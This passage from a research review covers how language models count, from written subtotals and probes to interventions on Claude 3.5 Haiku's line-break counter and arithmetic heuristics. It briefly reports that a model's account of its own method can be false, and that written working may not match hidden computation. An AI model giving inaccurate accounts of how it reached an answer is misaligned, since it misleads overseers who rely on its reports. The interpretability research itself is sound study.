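Only the combination of bars and written subtotals worked well for every model. Bars alone did little for most models, probably because they had to count several groups and add the counts without writing anything down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, perhaps because it reasons before it answers and could work out the subtotals while reasoning.

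Hasani and colleagues argue that this method has no upper limit in principle, as long as each group is small enough. The smaller models didn't achieve this. Qwen2.5 7B was right 95% of the time on divided lists of 11 to 20 items, which have about two groups. If it were equally reliable on every group, it would be right about 86% of the time on lists of 41 to 50 items, which have about six groups, but its accuracy was 24%. Groups of the same size must have become harder to handle in longer lists, possibly because the model lost track of which group it had reached. The researchers also put in the bars themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could divide a plain list correctly.

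### Items that a model can tell apart

Bars aren't necessary when the items differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, where models counted different records of cities and scores, written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the twelve groups of models. It helped less in long passages, where each record is harder to find. A model with a 5% chance of missing each record finds all 20 only 36% of the time.

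The researchers also trained two small transformers to count certain characters in scrambled text. One learned to write out each matching character before giving the total, and reached 95% accuracy. The other, with the same design and amount of training, answered immediately and reached only 21%. The first transformer's working contained no numbers, so listing the characters was enough to help.

In *Counting on Thinking*, seven models saw 20 to 60 letters, one per turn, and then said which of two target letters had occurred more often. To measure how much each letter affected the choice, the researchers fitted

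$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is how strongly the model prefers the first target to the second, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The value of $x_i$ is 1 if letter number $i$ is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 for any other letter. If the model counts, all the weights $w_i$ should be equal.

Without written reasoning, the last few letters had by far the most weight in the models' answers, and the models mostly did no better than an uninformed guess. With reasoning, the weights were nearly equal and the answers improved. A noisy accumulator would also give every letter equal weight, so this result alone doesn't prove exact counting. But the reasoning grew longer much more as the number of letters increased than as the two totals got closer. This suggests that the models went through the letters one at a time, since a counter needs a step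 for each letter however close the totals are.

The models didn't learn from feedback to do this without reasoning. Over ten games in one conversation, their immediate answers got worse, and they became more confident and relied even more on the latest letters.

### Rows of identical items

Reasoning produced no median gain in Dai and Fan's matched tests, which they attribute to the difficulty of connecting a written number to one of many identical letters. After numbering a record about Oslo, a model can look for the next record and stop when there are no more. If it were numbering identical a's, it could go on indefinitely, and it would already need the count to stop at the right point.

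Their comparison with another task supports this explanation. Models read a history of swaps between four objects and had to report where the objects ended up. Each swap has its own text, so the model can work through the history in writing. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer histories. The typical length they could handle rose 4.6-fold, while their counting capacity rose by only about 7%.

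For letters inside words, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that explicit reasoning, not larger models or further training, reliably produces correct counts. But a model can evidently reason before answering without keeping an accurate count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning version of Qwen on lists of 3 to 15 different common words. It gave the right number only 45% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. It also shared the ordinary model's tendency to give an even number for a list of odd length.

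### Whether the text shows how the model got its answer

A model's explanation of its answer can be false. For example, one model said it had used the addition method taught in schools, but its internal computation was different. Written working that the model produces before it answers is better evidence because the answer can depend on it, but researchers still need to check that it does.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* kept the text of the written working the same and blanked the hidden states of either the original records or the working. With the records blanked, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4-E4B. With the working blanked, it fell to 1% and 15%. When giving a total, these models were relying almost entirely on what they had written.

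A model can also depend on the hidden states behind its written subtotals as well as the visible digits. Hasani and colleagues took two lists with different subtotals and swapped the hidden states of one subtotal between them. For example, the working might still read "part 2: 4" but have the hidden states of a 6. The model then gave a total that reflected the transferred number, and the probability of its original total fell from almost 100% to well below 1%. The text and hidden states normally agree, but when they don't, someone who reads only the text will misjudge how the model got its total.

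Even when the final answer depends on a written subtotal, the text may not show how the model found it. Jia and colleagues examined 30 replies in which Gemini 3.7 Flash reasoned in writing about pictures of 80 to 200 dots. In six, it went through the dots row by row, and all six answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates. Only eight of those 24 answers were exact, and the average across all 24 was about seven too low. Both kinds of reply contain a list of numbers and a correct sum, so a reader has to check whether each number came from counting or estimating.

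This may explain why the model's exact range was 80 dots with written reasoning and 150 without it, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The model could still have used hidden reasoning when it showed no working, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

The evidence that the models in *Counting on Thinking* rely on their written counts is weaker. In some examples, the models went through the letters in order, wrote down intermediate counts and attended to those counts when answering. The paper notes that attention doesn't prove influence and that these examples were chosen as illustrations. It didn't test whether the models had already formed a count while reading the letters, in which case reasoning would only have made that count easier to use. Changing the written counts and seeing whether the answer changes to match would be a stronger test, as it was for the tags.

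### Counting by running code

A model with access to a programming tool can write a program to do the counting. The mechanism is then much easier to judge, because the program's text specifies what it will do with every input. A reader can see whether it adds one for each item or uses a shortcut such as halving the number of characters.

But even a correct program gives the wrong count if the model drops or adds items when copying the row into it. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy rows of identical items into a tool. Both copied exactly up to a few hundred items, then made errors like those they make when counting. This problem disappears if the program can read the original file directly.

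When a model can run code, its score therefore measures whether it uses a program, defines the items correctly and passes on the input intact. A program is usually the best choice for someone who just needs the number, but the score doesn't show how far the model can count on its own. With code, a model that can count 50 letters unaided and one that can count 500 could both get a perfect score on rows of 10,000 letters.

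Counting objects in pictures is different, because a program can't count them until something has found them. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the model found the objects itself, but some other systems use a separate object detector, so their scores depend largely on how well the detector works.

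## What is found inside networks that count

When a model answers without writing anything first, its hidden states are the only record of how it got its count. Researchers can copy all of them, but each is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. To find a count there, they either train a probe to read it or change the hidden states and see what happens to the answer.

### Reading a count and changing it

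The simplest probe is linear. It predicts the count as

$$\hat n = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to examples with known counts. A common score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true count that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect.

A high probe score means that someone could work out the count from the hidden state, but the probe may be detecting something else. In a row of identical words, for example, it could be detecting position instead of number.

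A count that appears to be inside a network may also come from the researchers' own arithmetic. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of a Go board. The training pictures had at most 49 black stones, and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to zero as soon as a picture had more. The researchers used a probe to check each of the board's 361 points for a black stone and added up the results, which gave the right total even for 120 stones. They call this total the model's "hidden number", but the addition happened outside the model, and the same method would get the total from the picture file itself.

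A model can also hold a genuine count that it doesn't use. Suppose two entries in a hidden state both equal the count, but later layers read only the second. A probe could recover the count perfectly from the first entry, but changing that entry would not affect the answer.

An intervention tests whether the answer depends on a hidden state. Researchers can *ablate* part of the state by replacing it with zeros or an average, *transplant* a state from a run on another input, or shift the state along the direction a probe uses. Ablation is the weakest of these tests, because damage to almost any part of a network can lower its accuracy. A transplant from a list of six items gives much better evidence of a count if it makes the model answer as though it had already counted six. An intervention that has no effect on the answer is harder to interpret, since the model may keep the count somewhere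 else or hold a second copy.

### Counting characters to break a line

The most detailed study of counting inside a commercial model looks at how the model predicts line breaks, a task that doesn't ask it for a number. Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model must track how many characters the line already has and judge whether the next word fits, but it receives tokens, which don't come with their lengths in characters.

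Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break lines in fixed-width text. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually broke lines in the right places, whatever the width. In their main example, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

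Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's hidden states for each count of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. They found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The count therefore doesn't lie along a single straight direction, even though a linear probe early in the network predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

Researchers also found ten *features*, which are directions identified by an automatic method that reconstructs each hidden state from a small number of them. Each feature is active over a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so the model can represent a position between them by activating both. The ranges widen as the count grows, much like those of number neurons in monkeys.

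A known problem in the theory of small transformers is that large counts need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Placing the counts along a curve through several dimensions solves this by keeping the vectors about equally long and neighbouring counts well apart. Some distant counts then get slightly similar vectors, but softmax makes this interference small.

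Each layer of the model contains several *attention heads*, each with its own attention pattern. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the previous line break, then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Different heads switch at different points, so together they indicate roughly how many tokens the line contains. To estimate the line's length in characters, the heads multiply this number by the average token length, about four characters, and then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

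Multiplying by an average length is a heuristic, but the adjustment could make it exact. If the line has $k$ tokens with lengths $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$ and the average length is $\mu$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i = k\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(\ell_i-\mu).$$

Each head makes only part of the correction needed to return the true number of characters, and the model improves the estimate by combining heads. Five heads in the first layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers gave 0.97.

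The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the tokens that end those lines. Certain heads compare the current position with that width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that each position lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. The same rotation works for any width in the range, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each width.

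The first such head isn't enough on its own, because it gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Other heads respond most at different distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter.

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

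### Changing and misleading the character count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by intervention. Removing the part of the hidden state that carries the character count made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. In the example with 42 characters, they then subtracted the average state for 42 and added the average for another count. Making this change only in the curve's six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Intervening on the number of characters remaining also worked.

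They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. They noticed that some counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to source code. In those files, it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the line break. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prose of the "aluminum" example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the line break.

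To find out whether any odd string would do this, the team tried 180 pairs of characters. Before the insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs, mostly related to code, such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more. Pairs that disrupted the counting heads more also tended to reduce the probability of the line break more. The model's accuracy on ordinary prose would have given testers no reason to suspect these strings.

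### An approximate process that gets sharper

The character counter looks approximate. Probes that predicted the exact count from activations after the early layers were typically off by about five characters, and the widening features resemble those of the approximate number system. In the "aluminum" example, the word is too long by two characters. If the model relied on an estimate with a normally distributed error of five characters, it would decide correctly only about two thirds of the time.

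The model's later layers seem to be more accurate than its early ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that the codes for different counts become more distinct from each other with each layer, so the early error doesn't determine the model's final accuracy. They report one average error for all counts, so we can't tell from it whether the error grows in proportion to the count. If it does, the Weber fraction would be at most about 0.1, below the typical human value of 0.15.

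The network's errors also have a different source from a person's. A person can give different estimates for the same dots, but a network in principle computes the same hidden state whenever it receives the same text. Its estimates vary because lines with the same number of characters contain different tokens. The mechanism is best described as an estimate that several heads improve, since nothing in it adds one for each character. It works across many line widths, but unusual text can still cause systematic errors.

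T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes at every layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
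| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 | 6 |

In the stronger models, the average states again lay on smooth curves, though mostly in three dimensions and in later layers than in Claude. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, a difference T-Tech attributes to training data. Of the two Pythia models, the smaller predicted far fewer line breaks correctly even though its count was slightly more readable to a probe, so a readable count is weak evidence that a model uses it. T-Tech made no interventions and used only one width, so its results support the curve in other models but not the rest of the mechanism.

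### A running total in short lists

Counting characters is part of predicting text, whereas most of the tests in earlier sections involve counting items. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied item counting in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, using lists of up to nine items such as "apple, apple, apple". Their main results come from Qwen2.5 7B and its vision-language version.

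CountScope is a tool that uses the model itself in place of a trained probe. It transplants the hidden states of one item into a short new prompt that contains a single placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. If the states of the fifth apple produce the answer "5", they carry that number in a form the model can use.

When the items were identical, the model gave each item's place in the list a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. The probability was lower when all the items were different, at 0.69 for the fourth item and 0.12 for the ninth. The model's internal count therefore depends on what the items are, contrary to the principle of abstraction.

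Hasani and colleagues then tested whether the model continues from a stored total. They took the states of the last $k$ items in one list and put them in place of the first $k$ items in another. If the model adds one to the most recent total, its answer should be

$$N_{\text{source}}+N_{\text{target}}-k.$$

Moving the last two items of a list of six into a list of five should give 9, but a model that processes all the items afresh should still output 5.

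They scored each transplant by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one. A score of 1 means the predicted answer completely replaced the original. When the question came before the list, the scores were 0.23 for one transplanted item, 0.90 for two and 0.71 for three. The result for two items is strong evidence of a running total, the central part of a counting procedure. But if the counter depended only on the latest count, as Hasani and colleagues describe it, one item should have been enough. The total may be spread over neighbouring tokens.

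When the question came after the list, the scores were only 0.10 to 0.16. The model then reads the whole list before it gets the instruction to count, so it may count differently or less consistently.

Other experiments suggest that the model doesn't always report the last total. When the researchers swapped the final items of two lists, the answer tended towards the largest count in the list. In an ordinary list, the largest count is also the last, so this rule gives the right answer. The model also tended to restart its count for each group of identical items. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple was 4 instead of 6, although a shorter interruption didn't reset the count. A reset could cause errors on mixed lists but not on uniform ones.

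Larger numbers appeared in later layers. In a 28-layer model, 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layers 5 and 16. Hasani and colleagues conclude that depth limits counting, which fits the theoretical point that a literal running total must move up a layer with each step. At the observed rate, 28 layers would be enough for fewer than 20 items. Models that count much further without writing must be doing more than keeping a running total this way, perhaps by handling several items at once.

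### Commas as a shortcut

The commas in these lists encoded the count at least as clearly as the words did. The third comma, for example, yielded "4". When all the items were different, CountScope decoded the count far more reliably from the commas than from the items.

Hasani and colleagues then replaced every comma's hidden states with those of the first comma and left the words unchanged. Performance fell by 0.75 on lists of identical items and by 0.97 on lists of different items, where 1 would be a complete loss. They conclude that the model uses separators as a shortcut for counting items.

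This intervention can't fully establish that conclusion, because the model could be counting words and storing the running total at each comma. Overwriting the commas would then erase a count of words. A list with a missing or doubled comma is a better test, because a model that counts commas should be wrong by one. Hasani and colleagues report counting failures on lists with irregular separators, which supports their explanation. A dependence on separators could also help explain why some larger models lose so much counting capacity when section signs replace commas, although nobody has traced those failures to the same mechanism.

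In larger pictures, vision-language models also stored the total more clearly in patches of background than in the objects. Lines dividing a picture into four regions raised accuracy for 10 to 20 objects from 10% to 50%, even though the model wrote no subtotals. The lines may have let it keep smaller counts in separate parts of the picture.

### Moving the count in larger models

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan looked for a running total in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using rows much longer than nine items. At the final token of the prompt, a linear probe in an early layer gave the exact count between 69% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, probe accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

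They then changed the model's states in several ways:

| Change | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Shift the readable count at the final token | Almost none in any model |
| Replace the whole last-layer state at the final token | First token of the answer comes from the other prompt |
| Shift the count at every item, from the middle layers on | Moves by 0.2 to 0.5 per item in three models, little in the other three |
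| Replace the states of the last 8 to 12 items | Model often continues from the other row's count |

In the first result, a probe can read the count but the model doesn't use it, at least not in that place and form. From this alone, Dai and Fan might have concluded that the models had no usable count. The later changes suggest that the middle layers collect the count at the items themselves before passing it to the final token. The whole last-layer state works for the less interesting reason that it contains the number the model is about to write. Dai and Fan found that the same output channel also carries numbers the model merely copies.

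In the last experiment, they kept the text of one row but replaced the model's internal states for the last items with those from a row of a different length, then let the model continue reading. The model's answer exactly matched a count continued from the transplanted total in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Using states from a row of the same length had no effect. These matches are hard to explain without some kind of running total, but about half of the answers across the three models did not match.

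The mechanism that keeps the running total may not be specific to counting. Dai and Fan made the same kind of change in gemma-4-26b while it tracked objects that swapped places. The locations the model reported moved towards the transplanted ones in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a control change. These ranges overlap, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the count can be transferred.

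To separate number from length, the experiments also used rows that mixed the counted item with others. In these rows, probes could read the count and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions. The models still answered poorly, and for three of the six, the probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

When the true count exceeded a model's counting capacity, the early probe's reading still rose with the count, but more slowly, while the last layer's reading fell. Shifting the count at every item had almost no effect at these counts, even in the three models that had responded to it within their capacity. A rough signal of size therefore remains after exact counting fails, but the models no longer use it to answer.

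### Seven models with different mistakes

Even on very short lists, a model can give a wrong answer while the count is readable inside the network. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, which were common words, rare words, words from other languages or random strings. Six models had to give the number immediately, and one reasoning model could write before answering.

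The models made different mistakes, which should have been similar if the models shared one bottleneck, such as difficulty with tokens or long lists. In the table, the even-length advantage is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points. The other columns are for lists of common words.

| Model | Correct | Even-length advantage | Wrong answers that were too low | Probe correct when model was wrong |
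|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 86% | 10 | 11% | 86% |
| Qwen 32B | 70% | 40 | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen 14B | 58% | 36 | 75% | 89% |
| R1-Distill (based on Qwen 32B) | 45% | 39 | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 70B | 43% | −24 | 99% | 96% |
| Gemma 27B | 38% | 24 | 94% | 90% |
| OLMo 32B | 30% | 5 | 95% | 95% |

Qwen 32B was right for every list of ten common words, 5% of lists of eleven and 75% of lists of twelve. It usually answered 12 for eleven words and 14 for fifteen. Llama answered too low, while OLMo's mistakes clustered on a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Models from the same family did not always agree. A smaller Gemma model tended to repeat one mid-range number for longer lists, so it did better on odd lengths than on even ones.

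Random strings took about four times as many tokens as common words, but all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Extra tokens therefore can't explain the errors, though random strings are also easier to tell apart than everyday nouns.

Ait Hou and colleagues trained linear probes to read the true count from the last layer, just before the model answered. When the model was wrong, the probe still gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true count among the errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. Another probe, trained to read the number the model gave, was only 40% to 76% accurate on the same wrong answers, so the main probe was not just reading the model's answer.

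The probe could still have been reading the length of the text. In the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues print, lists of common words have exactly one token per word, so each extra word moves the answer one token later. A probe they trained on lists of up to ten words predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 words and was never right. The count doesn't lie on a straight line that continues indefinitely, which fits the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts.

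In Qwen 32B, the error on lists of eleven items appeared at the second digit. After the researchers supplied the first "1", the model gave "2" a probability of 0.89 and "1" a probability of 0.11. Readings from the middle layers had favoured the correct digit, which suggested that a late part of the network was pushing the answer towards an even number.

### A repair that doesn't transfer

Ait Hou and colleagues tried to counter that push by reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block. They used half of the odd-length errors to choose the best layer and the other half to test it. The change corrected 20% of errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake.

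Even in Qwen this is a poor repair, because it corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182, but it does show that the late block affects the odd-length errors. An earlier trial on eight examples had suggested success rates of about 70% in both families, but it chose the layer and tested it on the same few cases, which can be misleading.

A second method shifted Gemma's hidden states by the difference between the average state for the true count and the average state for the wrong answer. This corrected 28% of Gemma's errors, so its hidden states could influence the answer too. But on a set of lists that Gemma had counted correctly, the method reduced accuracy from 100% to 35%. It needs the true count in advance, so it is useful only as an experiment.

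The team then tried to predict where the first repair would work. They expected almost no effect in a Mistral model, based on the spread of its wrong answers, but the repair corrected 28% of the errors. Two models with matching mistakes can therefore respond differently to the same repair.

The odd-length errors seem to come from answering immediately. Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B were right at least 97% of the time when asked to write out the items before giving a total. The even-length advantage also grows in later training. For Qwen 32B on common words, it rose from 47 points before instruction tuning to 77 after.

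### Is the right answer already there?

Several other studies from 2026 also find that a count can be read from inside a model even when its answer is wrong. Some conclude that the model has counted correctly but can't express the result. The evidence that a count is readable is much stronger than the evidence that the model has reached a final answer and something blocks it from giving that answer.

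Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five small models on lists such as ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, and the 3B version answered 14. Linear probes recovered the right count from nearly every layer. Venkatesh also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the answer would be at that point. In the models that failed, the wrong number became fixed in a feed-forward block 85% to 93% of the way through the network.

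Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count. But in the 1B model, the logit lens gave 12 just before the block for every reported length from 7 to 15, so a probe could read the right count but the model's own output step could not. Each probe was also trained on at most 13 prompts in which the count matched the number of tokens, so it may have detected length rather than count. Length also affected one of the models that succeeded. Qwen2.5 3B gave the right answer for ten apples, but still answered 10 when one of them was replaced with a banana.

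When models count letters within words, they partly lose the right number before the last layers. Datta and colleagues tested six open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on counts from 1 to 3. Most were not much better than chance. The Qwen and Gemma base models usually answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

Probes found the count at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers when tested on words that were not in their training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model answers, a probe on Qwen2.5 3B never reached 80%, so some of the information did not get there. The last layer then made errors more likely by raising the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5 3B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. The count in the word's hidden state might come from remembered spelling rather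 than from counting letters.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes a geometric explanation. A model scores each output token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that token. Garcia found that the directions probes use to read counts are nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. Garcia acknowledges that random directions give similar values. In the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Later layers can also convert a count stored in almost any direction into the right output, so a small cosine alone doesn't indicate a fault.

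The attempted repairs are better evidence of where the problem lies:

| Study and model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh, Llama 3.2 1B | Remove the late block's output | No wrong answer became right |
| Venkatesh, Llama 3.2 3B | Replace it with an average from lists of different words | Exact for 3 of 6 lengths, off by one for the rest |
| Garcia, Qwen3-8B | Retrain the vectors for nine digits | 61% if it must choose a digit, 0% in free text |
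| Garcia, Qwen3-8B | Retrain a small addition to the attention weights | 83% in free text |

If a model had already computed the answer and one faulty block kept it from being output, removing that block should reveal the answer. That never happened in Llama 1B. In Llama 3B, the near misses suggest that a fairly accurate count was available, though not always an exact one. Garcia's second repair worked best, but it changed 7.67 million attention parameters. Training that many parameters may teach a model a new way to count, so the repair's success doesn't prove that the original model had the answer.

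Pang and colleagues offer a more direct test for pictures. Their model could not name the number of stones in a picture when there were 50 to 99, but it could judge whether a picture and a row of characters contained the same number. Accuracy was above 70% for most of this range, compared with 50% for guessing. The model itself had to use the quantity, with nothing added by the researchers. This is good evidence that it had some representation of quantity beyond its training range, though an approximate one could be enough for this task.

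Pang and colleagues also took pictures whose stones the model could count and hid between one and five of the stones their probe had found. The model's answer dropped by exactly the number hidden. The model was therefore using the individual stones within its training range, but the test doesn't show whether it had added up the stones in pictures it got wrong.

### How flexible the match can be

All these studies look for a match between hidden states and some quantity in a proposed algorithm. *Causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as the counting loop with its total $c_t$, and a map from hidden states to values of $c_t$. The researcher then replaces the hidden states that represent the total in one run with those from another. If the network's answer always changes as the algorithm's would under the same swap, the algorithm is called an abstraction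 of the network.

Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this standard is meaningless if researchers can make the map as complicated as they like. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. In their experiments, flexible maps reached a perfect score on language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

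If a researcher uses a complicated enough map to read a count from a network's hidden states, interventions on that count can succeed even if the network never computes a total. Suppose every input produces a different hidden state, so that each state identifies its input. The map can then look up the input, count the items itself and label the state with the total. When the researcher changes the total from 6 to 9, the map only has to select a hidden state that makes the network output 9, so the intervention succeeds every time.

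Requiring a linear map removes most of this freedom, but it can hide a real mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional linear probes and made little progress, because the character count lies on a curve and they were looking for the wrong quantities. A researcher who allows curves should keep the map simple, test it on inputs not used to fit it, and try the same method on a network with random weights.

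Transplants of whole hidden states avoid the problem because they need no fitted map. Hasani and colleagues predicted the new total by simple arithmetic, and the model's own later layers produced the answer. But a whole state also carries everything else about the item, so when a transplant succeeds, it is harder to tell exactly what moved. The six-dimensional change in Claude is more specific, but it depends on which dimensions the researchers chose.

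A proposed mechanism is also more credible if it predicts something the researchers didn't rely on to find it. Gurnee and colleagues expected "@@" to disturb line breaks in prose because of what the counting heads did in code. A memorised mapping from states to counts would have given them no reason to try it.

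## Heuristics and algorithms inside models that do arithmetic

Arithmetic is the closest comparison for counting inside a language model, because counting is repeated addition of one. In both tasks, a model could get the right number from a general procedure, from memory or from a mixture of partial rules. Researchers have traced arithmetic to individual neurons but disagree about whether those neurons carry out an algorithm.

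A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. It has a fixed output vector and an activation that depends on the hidden state it receives. The network multiplies the vector by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state. If the vector promotes the token "158", the neuron raises the score of that answer whenever it is active.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each number is a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, which gets 97% of additions right for numbers up to 300.

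To find the parts that matter, the team replaced the output of one part at a time with its output on a different problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token. Feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The team tested this set of parts, or *circuit*, by replacing everything outside it with average values. On problems the model had solved, the circuit's "faithfulness" was 0.96, on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with only average values scores 0. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, was enough for correct answers.

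Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as results divisible by 8, or to digit patterns, such as results ending in 64. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass that information to later layers.

No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. As a simplified illustration, suppose three neurons each add one point to every answer that fits their pattern:

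| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 161 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 248 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The real model combines far more neurons, with unequal weights. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are separate and unordered. The model isn't using a lookup table with one neuron per problem, since there are 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300 and only 3,200 important neurons for addition.

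An automatic method matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. A match required a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most and those that fit the heuristic. This threshold is easier to meet for some heuristics than for others. A neuron with no preference would overlap by about 50% with "the first number is even", but by only about 8% with a particular remainder after division by 13. The 91% therefore probably includes some weak matches.

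Removing neurons gives better evidence that the heuristic labels predict which neurons a problem depends on. When the team removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. In a second test, the team removed neurons whose heuristics fit each problem, which lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number whose heuristics didn't fit. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

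The model could fail on a problem because too few heuristics apply to it, or because those that apply support the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones. On average, the failed problems had more neurons whose heuristics applied, which counts against the first explanation. Those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score than the ones in solved problems did, which favours the second. But the difference is small, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the same neurons supported the wrong answer the model gave.

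### Two paths to one sum

Anthropic's researchers found a related mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, one path computes roughly how large the sum is while another finds its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, they work like this:

1. The size path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and gives a sum near 92.
2. The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gives a sum ending in 5, using what amounts to a memorised table of single-digit sums.
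3. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is closer, it gets the most support.

No step in this process adds the tens digits or carries a one. The size path works with each number as a whole, so it doesn't need a carry.

The researchers tested the paths by suppressing individual signals. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 would. Suppressing "ends in 9" made it answer 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The last-digit path can evidently change without the size path changing, but the researchers can't always predict the new digit.

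The model also uses the last-digit path when no sum is written out. The signal for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Replacing it with the signal for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

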